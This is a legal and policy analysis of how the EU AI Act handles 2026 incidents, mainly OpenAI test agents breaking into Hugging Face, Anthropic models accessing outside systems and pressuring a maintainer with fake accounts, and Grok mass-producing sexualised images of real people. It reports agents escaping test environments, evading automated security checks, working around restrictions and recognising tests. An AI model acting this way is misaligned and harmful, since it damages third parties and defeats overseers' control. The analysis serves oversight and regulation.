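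US state laws in California, New York and Illinois set a higher threshold for reporting. They share one definition of a "critical safety incident", which Arnold and Llerena (2026) examine in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. Three of its four categories require actual harm, and one of these requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars in damage. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The break-in may meet some of these conditions, but Arnold and Llerena doubt that it meets all of them. They object that judging whether an agent deceived anyone, or what its behaviour implies for future risk, requires the information a report is supposed to provide.

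### A research model that was never for sale

The second dispute is whether the reporting rules cover an unreleased model. Küsters, a digital policy expert at the think tank cep, argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the break-in probably falls outside the rules. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. The research model was unreleased and the test was internal. Küsters concludes that there was no clear channel for reporting the incident to the AI Office.

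The Act's definitions of a general-purpose model and of a provider support this. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary, points out that under the two definitions together, a model that never reaches the market has no provider to report on it. The commentary attributes this problem to legislators who had a finished, static model in mind.

One reply is that the stricter duties cover a model's whole lifecycle. Signatories of the Code recognise that they should manage risks during development "before and after a model has been placed on the market", and Commitment 9 requires them to report incidents over the same period. The European Commission notes that the Act itself requires providers to notify it when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models. So the research exemption can't mean that a provider has no duties before release.

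This reply works well for a model that a company is preparing to sell. If OpenAI had been testing its next commercial model and had released it in September, the break-in would belong to the early life of a model that the Act clearly covers, though a July deadline for a model released in September would still be awkward. For a prototype that stays in the laboratory, the reply is circular, because a lifecycle that runs "before and after" release seems to require a release.

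Recital 97 may also bring a model used only internally within the Act's scope. *Are you a GPAI model provider*, a guide by the law firm Weil, says such use counts if the model is essential to a service or affects people's rights. The research model was not essential to any of OpenAI's services, and whether it affected people's rights depends on what was in the private data. But the recital also keeps the relevant duties in place for models with systemic risk, without mentioning these conditions. In *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, Andrš (2026) warns companies not to assume that a model is out of scope because it stays in-house. Andrš considers this especially important when AI systems create new versions of themselves, since this often happens inside the laboratory.

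The recital is good evidence that legislators did not want the most powerful models to escape the rules merely because their developers had not released them. But it is not enough by itself, because EU courts use recitals to interpret a law's articles, not to override them. OpenAI could also argue that "relevant" duties are only those that make sense for an unreleased model, and then dispute which ones do. The duty to report an attack on another company seems to make perfect sense for such a model.

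Others stress that the incident harmed real third parties. Article 2(8) exempts the activity of testing, and breaking into Hugging Face was not part of the test that OpenAI had set up. The exemption also does not cover testing in real-world conditions. This phrase normally refers to trials that a company deliberately runs outside the laboratory, but OpenAI was trying to keep its test inside. Even so, the exemption makes most sense if the dangers of research stay in the laboratory, and in this case they reached Hugging Face.

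This is hard to dispute as a matter of fairness, but it only removes the obstacle of Article 2(8). OpenAI would still have a reporting duty under Article 55 only if it were the provider of a model that the Act covers, and harm to outsiders does not place a model on the market. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that lawyers still disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) also raises the question of whether it covers models that escape from tests.

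### GPT-5.6 Sol, the second model

The AI Office has a stronger case with GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's report distinguishes the GPT-5.6 agents in the test from the version "commercially available to external users", but gives no release date. On 23 July, Al Jazeera's *How are companies, governments responding to the OpenAI hack?* described GPT-5.6 Sol as OpenAI's latest model, in contrast to the unreleased one, and The Next Web called it the company's flagship later that month. Arnold and Llerena also call only the other model "unreleased", although a few lines later they attribute the incident to "systems not yet available to the public".

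Sol was therefore almost certainly on sale when OpenAI disclosed the break-in on 21 July, and very probably during the break-in the week before. Customers in the EU could probably use it by then, judging by how OpenAI usually sells its models, but an EU release date would be better evidence.

The Code's glossary treats all versions of a model as one model for risk assessment, specifically including versions with few or no safeguards. This largely answers an objection OpenAI could raise, that the Sol agents in the test were not the product its customers use because they ran without the usual filters and with reduced safeguards. The glossary does not fully rule out the exemption in Article 2(8), since a company can test a new version of a released model before releasing that version. But the exemption depends on whether the model is on the market, and the Commission counts later versions as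 part of the same model.

A better objection is that Sol played a small part. One Sol agent reproduced a technique that another agent had found, ran code on one of Hugging Face's servers and obtained temporary credentials, but could not get much further. Other Sol agents copied a small number of rows from private datasets. Taken alone, Sol's actions might not amount to a serious breach. But Commitment 9 requires a signatory to report if its model's involvement led to the breach "directly or indirectly". Sol agents also used the message board where the whole group shared its discoveries, so dividing the break-in into a separate incident for each model would be artificial.

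So OpenAI probably had to report the break-in because of the less important model involved. If the test had involved only the research model, the company's agents could have done nearly as much damage, but its duty to report would have been far less certain.

The research model might also count as a version of a model on sale. The Commission would treat it as one if both came from the same main training run. OpenAI's report describes the research model as comparable in scale to Sol, but that does not show whether the two share a training run, which the AI Office could ask OpenAI.

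### Mythos Preview and the meaning of "the market"

Some models fall between internal use and public release. In April 2026, Anthropic decided that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, was too good at hacking for a general release, and gave it to selected organisations so that they could secure their software. If agents running on Mythos Preview had attacked another company that spring, would Anthropic have had to report it?

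The duty to report depends on whether Anthropic had placed Mythos Preview on the EU market. The Act's definition of placing a model on the market doesn't require a minimum number of customers or public availability. If a single organisation received Mythos Preview for use in the EU, Anthropic most likely placed it on the market that day.

The selected organisations received Mythos Preview to find weaknesses in their own software, which is ordinary use of a product, even if Anthropic learned from the results. Anthropic could reply that it was still testing the model with their help. This would be persuasive if they had only evaluated the model and sent back their findings.

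The alternative would be to keep the model out of the EU. Weil advises American providers that want to stay outside the Act to exclude EU use in their contracts. If Anthropic did so, and nobody brought the model into the EU anyway, Mythos Preview was not on the EU market. There seems to be no public information on whether any of the organisations used it there.

If a participant in the United States ran a Mythos agent on its own software and the agent attacked a hospital's server in Frankfurt, the harm would occur in the EU, but Anthropic's duties as a provider would depend on where it had supplied the model. A company that limited its most dangerous model to a few customers outside the EU could therefore have fewer duties towards the AI Office for that model than for a weaker one that everyone can use. Limiting access is often the safer choice, and it would be perverse to penalise it, but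 the AI Office would know least about the models that developers consider too dangerous to release.

### How the EU found out

Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament who co-led its work on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog. Fischer reports, as do Presta and Herbosch, that OpenAI also informed the AI Office. The Office judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation (see the next section). The complaint is therefore mainly about who heard first, but the date of OpenAI's report to the Office does not appear to be public.

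OpenAI published its post on 21 July, and the Code's deadline for reporting a serious cybersecurity breach was 25 July. The company could have met that deadline even if it had told the AI Office four days after the public. Prompt public disclosure is good, and Hugging Face, which most needed to know, heard on 20 July. But Benifei has a point. A reporting duty gives officials little early warning if they can read the news before they receive the report. Until the report arrives, they also depend on the company choosing to publish anything.

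Other disclosures that year were slower. An OpenAI agent breached a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. According to Fischer and Presta, OpenAI took a month to tell the government, and then wrote to a general public inbox. OpenAI later apologised for its handling of the case. Google's Gemini hacked three companies during a test by an outside laboratory, and Google told the public almost two months later, when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment.

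OpenAI has not treated every incident the same way either. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reports that a Commission spokesperson confirmed the company had filed no formal report on the "RubyGems" incident, though the AI Office knew of it and was in contact with OpenAI. The company did file a report after its agents took over a German wiki. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* says that outside researchers discovered what the agents were doing, while OpenAI's monitoring and the AI Office had both missed it. The five-day reporting period starts only when the provider becomes aware of an incident, so the duty to report does little for incidents the provider fails to detect.

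### Closing the gap

Küsters wants the Commission to clarify how providers should report serious incidents that arise from pre-release tests. It could do this through the Code, guidance on Article 55 or a separate mechanism. Guidance is the quickest option, and it could confirm that a serious cybersecurity breach is reportable and that a version without safeguards is still the same model. But if the Act leaves out models that never reach the market, guidance can't extend the Act to cover them.

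A new commitment in the Code could cover such models for companies willing to sign it, since signatories can promise more than the law requires. To bind other companies, the EU would have to amend the Act. A narrow amendment could keep research before release exempt but require companies to report any test that caused serious harm, or a serious security breach, outside their own systems. This would have covered the Hugging Face break-in whichever model was responsible.

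Arnold and Llerena would go further, though they are writing mainly for American lawmakers. They want reporting to depend on whether an event would change what governments or the public understand about the risks. Unexpected behaviour, advanced abilities in biology or cyber offence, and security failures could all qualify before anyone is harmed. Under that test, OpenAI might have had to report in May or June, when its agents first got onto the internet. The drawback is more reports, many of them about minor events. Arnold and Llerena would keep the reporting requirements light, let companies send a simple notice first and the details after they have dealt with the problem, and give authorities the power to investigate.

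Companies might test less if every mishap in a test brought in the authorities. OpenAI was, after all, trying to find out how dangerous its models were. Arnold and Llerena suggest minimum testing requirements so that a company can't avoid reporting incidents by not testing. The EU already has such requirements for models with systemic risk that companies plan to put on the market. A new reporting duty would probably need its own minimum testing requirements for models that are never released.

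The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports a different proposal from Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, who wants the law to make companies publish their agents' traces. These record what engineers asked for and what the agents did, so outsiders could check a company's account against them. However, the traces of this break-in also contain working attack techniques and stolen credentials. Companies would have to remove a good deal before publication, and readers would have to trust them not to remove too much. Giving the full traces to an independent investigator would avoid most of these problems.

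Küsters points to aviation, where independent investigators examine crashes on test flights as well as ordinary ones. The comparison is apt because an aircraft can harm people on the ground before it is on sale. The investigators' task is to prevent further accidents, and they leave questions of blame to others. The AI Office would find this role harder, since a company that may be fined has good reason to volunteer as little as possible. Küsters leaves open whether the Office could take it on within its present mandate and resources.

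METR and Redwood Research came closest to filling the role in this case. They found that the agents had evaded automated security checks at both companies but had made less effort to avoid human observers, which is useful to anyone designing sandboxes. But they could investigate only because OpenAI allowed it. An official investigator would need a legal right to the records from early May onwards, and would need it before a company routinely deleted them.

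## The Commission's first requests to OpenAI and Anthropic

The AI Office has had a legal right to demand such records since 2 August 2026. It sent its first formal requests for information three weeks later, and by October it was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about AI agents that had broken into other organisations' systems. By early December, these inquiries had led to more questions but apparently not to a model evaluation, an order or a fine.

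Only the Commission can carry out such a review. The Act gives it exclusive jurisdiction over the rules for general-purpose models, and it delegates this authority to the AI Office (Orrick, 2024). A national authority that learns of a dangerous flaw in a model can ask the Commission to use its powers but can't use them itself.

### The general requests of August

The requests of 24 August were compliance checks. Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers in the EU, reports that they were titled "Simple request for information" and that providers in the stricter tier got extra questions on Article 55. The requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president responsible for technology, did not tell Euractiv which companies had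 received them.

The Commission can request information from a provider without suspecting a breach. Under *Article 91*, in the European Commission's edition, it may demand the documents that the provider has to keep under Articles 53 and 55, and anything else it needs to assess whether the provider complies. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, the information required, the deadline, and the fines for an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer. The AI Office can choose to hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider first.

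The word "simple" is a little misleading, because a provider that ignores any request under Article 91 of the AI Act can be liable for a fine. In EU competition law, by contrast, a company can ignore a simple request without risking a fine, and the Commission has to adopt a formal decision to compel an answer.

A provider can contest very little at this stage. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets the procedure for evaluations and fines, lets it ask for more time, with reasons, before the deadline expires. The provider could also argue that the Commission doesn't need some of the information, but if it withheld that information, it would probably end up making the argument in a dispute over a fine.

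### The questions about incidents

On 9 October, dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported that the Commission had demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic after several cyberattacks by AI systems that were out of control. On the same day, the Act's Scientific Panel held a special meeting on loss of control. The panel also discussed whether people can still monitor the newest models and the prospect of AI systems improving themselves, according to the European Commission's *AI Act Scientific Panel*.

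Virkkunen said in a speech in Dublin on 14 October that the AI Office had "started enforcing these rules". She mentioned requests about security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. News reports linked her remarks to the two companies' incidents, but she seems to have been describing the general requests. Constantin reports that five days before the speech, she had told the panel that the first requests went to providers of the most advanced models around the world, and that one question was whether models run in environments they can't break out of.

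According to a Euronews report relayed by Constantin, two incidents that summer prompted the requests to OpenAI and Anthropic: the Hugging Face break-in, and a case in which one of Anthropic's models accessed the systems of three other organisations without permission. The companies had volunteered some documents, but the AI Office considered them insufficient.

In November, the Commission asked the companies for more information. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises a report that the new questions covered the number of incidents, where the EU was affected and what the companies had changed in response. The Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are technically harder to monitor. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, published on 25 November, confirms most of this and adds that the panel had contributed questions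 since its October meeting.

| | General requests | Requests about incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 24 August 2026 | Reported from 9 October, with further questions reported in November |
| Recipients | Providers of general-purpose models, with extra questions for the stricter tier | OpenAI and Anthropic |
| Reason | The start of the Commission's powers | Agents breaking into outside systems |
| Questions | Security, external evaluation, monitoring of use, copyright | Every breach of containment, effects in the EU, changes to risk assessments and to safety and security practices |

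It isn't clear whether the October and November questions belong to one formal request or several. Neither the companies' answers nor their deadlines are public. The further questions suggest that the first answers did not satisfy the AI Office, but the Office could also have been responding to new incidents that came to light in October.

The most important question is what the companies changed in their risk assessments. Normally the AI Office might not notice if a company failed to reopen its assessment, but now OpenAI and Anthropic have to answer. If either changed nothing, it will have to explain why agents breaking into other organisations did not undermine its case for accepting the risk.

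The Commission asked for "all instances" of broken containment, but a company can list only the incidents it has found. OpenAI's own monitoring, for example, missed the takeover of the German wiki. However, a company can be fined for an incomplete answer if it was negligent, so both companies have a reason to search their old logs before they reply.

### What happened at Anthropic

The access to three outside organisations was one of several incidents involving Anthropic in 2026. Another happened in July, during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. The institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) describes how Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The test ran with internet access and without the model's usual cyber safeguards. The institute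 reports that no harm resulted.

Anthropic published its own review, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, on 9 October 2026, the day of the panel's special meeting. The company reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases, the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

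Some of these events fit the Act's categories better than others. Unauthorised access to other organisations' systems could be a serious cybersecurity breach, depending on what the model did there. The institute's test looks more like a near miss, and Anthropic was not running it. Several of the events took place during testing, so the dispute over the research exemption in Article 2(8) affects Anthropic as well as OpenAI. Virkkunen apparently doesn't expect that dispute to be a serious obstacle, since on 9 October she called the existing rules perfectly adequate for dealing with rogue agents, according to The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026).

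The UK institute also found that newer Claude models attacked less often in the same scenario, but their outputs more often described it as a test. The models may have attacked less partly because they recognised the test. The AI Office would face the same problem if it later tested the models itself.

### What the Commission could do next

An information request is the mildest of the Commission's powers. The others are in *Article 92*, *Article 93* and *Article 101*, which the European Commission publishes in the version amended by the Omnibus:

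| Power | What the Commission must show first | What the provider can do |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluate the model (Article 92) | That the answers to its questions are insufficient, or that it is investigating a systemic risk | Object to the choice of experts |
| Require mitigation (Article 93) | That an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk in the EU | Comment first, or offer commitments |
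| Require restriction, withdrawal or recall (Article 93) | That the measure is necessary and appropriate | Comment first, or offer commitments |
| Impose a fine (Article 101) | That the provider broke the rules intentionally or negligently | Answer the preliminary findings, see the file, go to court |

The AI Office must consult the AI Board before it evaluates a model. The Office can offer the provider a structured dialogue before it asks for access or requires measures. The steps don't have to come in strict order. For example, the Office can start an evaluation to investigate a systemic risk without sending questions first.

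The AI Act mentions evaluating a model through programming interfaces and source code. The European Commission's procedural rules also allow access to the model's parameters and the computers it runs on, and this access can match or exceed what the provider's own employees have. The Commission can make the provider turn off logging so that the company can't watch what the testers are doing.

The Commission may appoint outside experts to do the work. It has to consider whether they share owners, staff or resources with a provider, and whether they have had contracts with one in at least the previous 12 months. The provider can object to an expert, but the Commission may dismiss the expert on that basis only if the objection proves "manifestly and unequivocally" that the expert doesn't meet the criteria. CCIA Europe, a trade association for technology companies, had argued that the draft rules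 needed "significant improvements" (CCIA Europe, 2026), but it does not appear to have won many changes on access.

For the summer's incidents, an evaluation could show how readily a model tries to escape from a test environment, but it would be less useful for explaining why OpenAI's staff let the tests continue after an alert in June. The Commission would learn more about that from internal messages and logs, which it can demand under Article 91.

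Article 93 lets the Commission "request" measures from a provider, which can be fined if it refuses. These measures can include complying with Article 53 and with Article 54, which concerns the provider's representative in the EU, but Article 93 doesn't list the stricter duties in Article 55. The Act therefore gives the Commission no express power to order a provider to reopen its risk assessment.

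The Commission can work around this. It can fine the provider for breaching Article 55, or evaluate the model and then require mitigation. It could also cite the Act's preamble (reproduced by Springlex), which describes requests for "appropriate measures" in general terms. But if a provider's only failing was an outdated assessment, these routes would be slower than an order to update it.

Article 93 sets the fewest conditions for withdrawal, the harshest measure. The Commission must evaluate a model before requiring mitigation, but the article's wording would allow it to require a provider to withdraw a model without an evaluation. In practice, this would be hard to defend under the general EU principle of proportionality unless the danger was urgent or a milder measure had failed.

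Article 94 also gives providers the procedural rights in the EU's regulation on product safety checks. The Commission must state the exact grounds for a measure and normally give the provider at least 10 working days to comment. In an emergency, it can act first and hear the provider afterwards.

The procedural rules let the Commission keep a model off the market as an interim measure before it opens a case, if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests. The Commission needs only a prima facie finding that the provider broke the rules, meaning that the evidence points to an infringement at first sight. But if the provider had followed the rules and someone then discovered a dangerous jailbreak, the Commission would have to rely on Article 93 instead.

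A provider might also dispute whether this power is valid. The Act allows the Commission to set the details of evaluations and proceedings for fines in an implementing regulation, but doesn't mention interim measures for model providers. The Commission could reply that Article 93 already lets it restrict or withdraw a model, and that an urgent version of the same power is one of those details. No court has considered the question yet.

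The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the percentage sets the limit for any company with a turnover above €500 million. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) gives a maximum of more than €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company. It also gives a lower maximum of 1 per cent for withholding information or access, but Article 101 has only one limit, which covers those failures too.

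The Commission must first send the provider its preliminary findings. The provider then has at least 21 days to reply, in no more than 50 pages plus evidence. It can ask to see the Commission's file only at this point. Generally, only its outside lawyers, economists and technical experts may read the unredacted documents. If the Commission imposes a fine, the Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase it.

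The Commission normally has five years from the end of an infringement to impose a fine. Each request for information restarts that period, up to a total of ten years. If a company's unlawful failure to report an incident ended on 25 July 2026, a request about it on 14 October 2026 would extend the deadline to October 2031, and further steps could extend it to July 2036. Time spent in court does not count towards these limits.

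The Commission can reopen a case it closed without a fine if the provider breaks its commitments, if the decision rested on incomplete or misleading information, or if the model's systemic risks change significantly. A newly discovered vulnerability could count as such a change. Publishing an attack makes it available to far more people, which changes the risk even if, as the provider might object, the flaw itself isn't new.

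### Who can prompt a review

The Commission can act on its own initiative, as it did in August. The Scientific Panel is in the strongest position to press the Commission to act. The Commission appointed the panel's 60 independent experts in June 2026. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh chairs the panel, and its members include Yoshua Bengio and Matthias Samwald, who helped draft the Code.

*Article 90*, in the European Commission's edition, lets the panel send the AI Office a qualified alert when it has reason to suspect that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk" in the EU or belongs in the stricter tier. An alert of the second kind can lead to a designation. Every alert must name a contact at the provider, describe the facts and give the panel's reasons. The panel doesn't have to prove that anyone broke the law or was harmed, so a well-documented jailbreak could justify an alert even if it is far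 from being a serious incident.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* requires a majority of the panel to support an alert, which means 31 votes if all 60 seats are filled. Once the AI Office considers the alert complete, it has two weeks to decide whether to use its powers or close the alert, and it doesn't have to agree with the panel.

The panel can also ask the Commission to request information from a provider. A third of the members, or 20 people, must support this, and the member leading the work must show that the panel can't do its task without the information. The panel doesn't seem to have issued a qualified alert by early December. Instead, it helped write the questions to OpenAI and Anthropic, which was probably quicker because the AI Office was already investigating.

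Companies that build products on someone else's model have a formal right to complain. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) asks them to explain why they qualify and to give enough detail for the Commission to assess the alleged breach of Articles 53 to 55. They can't complain anonymously, which may discourage a small firm that depends on the provider it is complaining about. If a complaint leads to a case, the Commission must hear the company before closing the case.

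Employees and others with a professional connection to a provider can use the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* to report violations and answer follow-up questions anonymously. The legal journal eucrim reports that the AI Office promises to confirm receipt within seven working days and to give feedback within three months, or six in exceptional cases. EU law has protected these whistleblowers against retaliation since 2 August 2026. Staff are often the first to know about a problem. At OpenAI, some employees saw agents leaving the test environment in May, about two months before the break-in.

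The public can use a separate form, the European Commission's *AI Act complaints tool*, but it covers only AI systems and expressly excludes complaints about Articles 53 to 55. If a provider ignores an independent researcher's report of a serious flaw in a model, the researcher therefore has no formal way to complain about the provider's risk assessment. The researcher could complain about the company's chatbot, if the flaw shows up there, or try to interest members of the panel. Approaching the panel might work, because it can gather evidence on its own initiative and hold hearings, but the researcher would need to know whom to contact.

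To see how long a review might take, suppose that the panel issues an alert about the invented jailbreak described earlier, which raised the success rate of harmful biology requests from 1 to 60 per cent:

- two weeks for the AI Office to decide what to do;
- three weeks for the provider to answer questions;
- two weeks to consult the Board and arrange access to the model;
- four weeks of testing;
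- two weeks for the provider to comment on the measures that the Commission proposes.

That makes 13 weeks from the alert to a binding measure. Only the first and last figures come from the rules. The others are guesses and may well be too short. Skipping the questions would save three weeks. The provider in the example sent its updated Model Report after eight weeks, so the Commission's review is slower than the provider's own. Unless the Commission used its emergency powers, it would depend on the provider to fix the flaw in the meantime.

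### Does the AI Office have the staff?

Shortly before the powers took effect, Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the evaluation unit had 36 people. A Commission official gave slightly different figures to Soares (2026) in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. The official said the AI safety team had 38 people and the regulation and compliance team had 34, out of 145 in the whole office. The Commission has proposed 38 more posts, which depend on the EU's 2027 budget.

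Even if all the new posts went to the safety team, it would have only 76 people. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter thought 100 were necessary. The policy organisation Pour Demain, whose report Christoph cites, recommends having at least 160 staff by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models.

A small team can send questions and read the answers, but for evaluations the AI Office would need people who can run difficult tests on several companies' models, perhaps at the same time. Outside experts would help, but Christoph notes that few independent evaluators are qualified to assess the most advanced models. Many of them probably gained their experience by working with the companies, so the checks on independence could rule some of them out.

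Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the organisations behind a July letter calling for firm enforcement, told Soares that the office should concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models. This seems right, and the requests to OpenAI and Anthropic are consistent with it. But a flaw in a less prominent company's model could then go unexamined for a long time.

### Cooperation or confrontation

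In an open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk summarises, Pour Demain and other organisations ask the Commission to follow the information requests with "the full escalation ladder", from evaluations to market removal and fines. Two members of the European Parliament and the AI researcher Stuart Russell joined them. The group also points out that the strictest duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and wants the EU to be able to check those claims. The European Data Protection Board and the EU's fundamental rights agency have also called for strong enforcement, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act enforcement phase begins* (2026).

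There is political pressure in the other direction. Soares reports that after the Commission announced an €890 million fine against Google under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened consequences. The providers most likely to face enforcement under the AI Act are also American.

But the European Commission also has good reasons to start with cooperation. It prefers technical dialogues because they let it clarify questions and help providers improve their practices. A company will usually explain a failure more freely if it doesn't expect the explanation to be used in a decision to fine it. A formal decision about the summer's incidents would probably go to court, where the Commission might lose on whether the Act covers unreleased research models. Questions and dialogue can produce changes without settling that dispute.

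The Commission has not been unusually slow, either. By early December 2026, the AI Office had held its powers for only four months. Christoph compares the AI Act with the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. That law's duties for the largest platforms began to apply in August 2023, and the Commission opened formal proceedings against X within months. None of the early cases led to a fine in the first year, but Christoph argues that they made platforms take the law more seriously.

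The weakness of cooperation is that it relies on information from the companies. They had already volunteered documents, which the AI Office found insufficient, and OpenAI had missed or misjudged internal warnings. The open letter is persuasive on evaluations because more dialogue won't reveal what a company doesn't know. The argument for moving quickly to fines is weaker while the facts and the law are unsettled.

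Binding commitments could be a reasonable compromise. During a structured dialogue about possible measures, a provider in the stricter tier can offer to reduce a systemic risk, and the Commission can then make the offer legally binding and end the matter. OpenAI or Anthropic could promise, for example, to cut off internet access during cyber tests, stop a test whenever a monitoring alert goes unexplained, and let outside experts check compliance. Christoph sees commitments as a way to get results without years of litigation, but warns that if the AI Office accepts vague assurances, providers would learn that it wants to avoid a confrontation.

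## Grok: a harmful failure handled under other rules

The agents in the summer's incidents broke into the systems of companies and public bodies. Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, had already done more visible harm to ordinary people. Around the turn of 2026, users of the social network X used it to digitally undress women and children in photographs. The Commission responded under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), and lawmakers added a ban to the AI Act. The Act's rules for general-purpose models played no visible part in the response.

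### Millions of images in eleven days

Grok has a public account on X, where users could ask it to alter photos. In late December 2025, many began asking it to show real people without clothes, in bikinis or in sexual poses, and Grok posted the results publicly. Interest surged on 31 December, after Musk shared a Grok image of himself in a bikini. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, a New York Times analysis (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), found that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images from 31 December to 8 January, about fourteen times as many as in the previous nine days.

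Nobody needed a jailbreak. Users asked in plain words and Grok complied, so this was a failure mode more than a vulnerability.

The newspaper and the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British non-profit, separately estimated how many of the images were sexual:

| | New York Times | CCDH |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 31 December to 8 January | 29 December to 8 January |
| Images Grok posted | 4.4 million | 4.6 million |
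| Images examined | 525,000 | Random sample of 20,000 |
| What counted | Sexualised images of women | Sexualised images of men, women or children |
| Share | At least 41% | 65% |
| Estimated total | 1.8 million | 3.0 million, including 23,000 of children |

The CCDH counted underwear and swimwear as sexual, so its total includes more than nude images. Neither estimate separates images made with consent from those made without it. The figure for children rests on 101 images in the sample, and sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, describes all of these images of children as child sexual abuse material, a stronger term than the CCDH's "sexualized". Even a small fraction of the totals would still be very large. For comparison, Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for fake sexual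 images of real people, hosted 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023.

X's first change, on 8 January, limited image creation on Grok's account to paying users, which reduced the number of images. On 14 January (the date given in Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*), X stopped the account from producing images of real people in revealing clothing such as bikinis. Conger and colleagues found that Grok then largely ignored requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits.

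Neither change covered Grok's separate app or website, where users could still make sexual images in private. This suggests that xAI restricted one product but left the model's behaviour largely unchanged.

### Why the Commission used the Digital Services Act

The Commission opened a formal investigation of X on 26 January. According to the European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026), it is examining whether X properly assessed and reduced the systemic risks of building Grok into its platform. It is also examining whether X sent it a special risk assessment before launching Grok features that had a "critical impact" on those risks. The Commission also extended an older investigation into how X recommends posts.

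"Systemic risk" has a different meaning in the DSA. It covers risks that arise from a very large platform, such as the spread of illegal content, gender-based violence and harm to people's well-being. The Commission doesn't have to show that a risk comes from the most advanced AI capabilities or identify the model that produced the images.

The Commission also had little choice but to use the DSA in January. Its powers over model providers would not begin for another six months, and image abuse is not one of the Code's four specified risks. The DSA already applied to X and required it to assess features before launch. This made the case fairly simple, because the Commission could check whether X had sent a report on Grok. X could still argue that the features were not important enough to require one.

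X's record on assessing Grok's risks looks poor. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok. One rated the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item". Vergnolle concludes from the legal and technical links between X and Grok that each of Grok's three variants is either part of X or a related system that X had to assess, though X might argue that Grok is a separate service made by another company. Vergnolle also cites press reports that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, when Grok had tens of millions of monthly users.

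The investigation still appears to be open more than ten months later. On 3 December, Vergnolle referred to its outcome as still to come, and the Commission does not seem to have published any finding on Grok. In *How to actually protect against digital sexualized violence*, the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch calls on the Commission to act faster and more consistently against platforms and to impose substantial fines.

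### Could the AI Act have treated the harm as systemic?

As a signatory of the Code's safety chapter, xAI must look for systemic risks beyond the four fixed ones. Image abuse on this scale meets much of the Act's wider definition of systemic risk, because it harms fundamental rights and reached a great many people. Lawmakers wrote in the preamble to the Omnibus that such systems pose a "severe risk" and "enable abuse at scale".

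This failure is hard to classify as a systemic risk because such a risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. "Nudification" apps, which turn ordinary photos of people into fake nudes, existed long before this, and many of them presumably run on small models. Imran Ahmed, the CCDH's chief executive, told the Times that earlier tools never had Grok's distribution, ease of use or integration into a large platform. The distribution and integration come from X. Arguably, only a capable model can edit any photo so convincingly from a one-line request, but that argument gets weaker each year as cheaper models improve.

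The definition also requires that the risk can spread along the chain of products that use the model. This is easier to satisfy if other companies can build on the same image model, because the behaviour could then appear in their products too. But a chatbot may pass image requests to a separate model, which might not belong in the stricter tier.

Image abuse probably falls outside the definition, though a provider would struggle to justify never having considered the question. If it is outside, the Code would not require xAI to reopen its risk assessment, however many images Grok produced.

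xAI may still have had to report a serious incident, because mass-produced sexual images of identifiable people very plausibly breach data protection law. If the model belonged in the stricter tier and was new enough for the duties to apply already, the Code's 15-day deadline, counted from X's first restriction on 8 January, ran out on 23 January, three days before the Commission opened its investigation. There is no public sign that xAI filed one, and the Commission could not yet have fined it for failing to.

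### The ban that followed

Members of the European Parliament called for a ban within weeks, according to BABL AI's *EU Weighs Ban on ‘Nudification’ Apps After Grok Deepfake Scandal* (2026). They could attach it to the Omnibus, which was already under discussion. Parliament and the member states reached a provisional deal by early May, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026).

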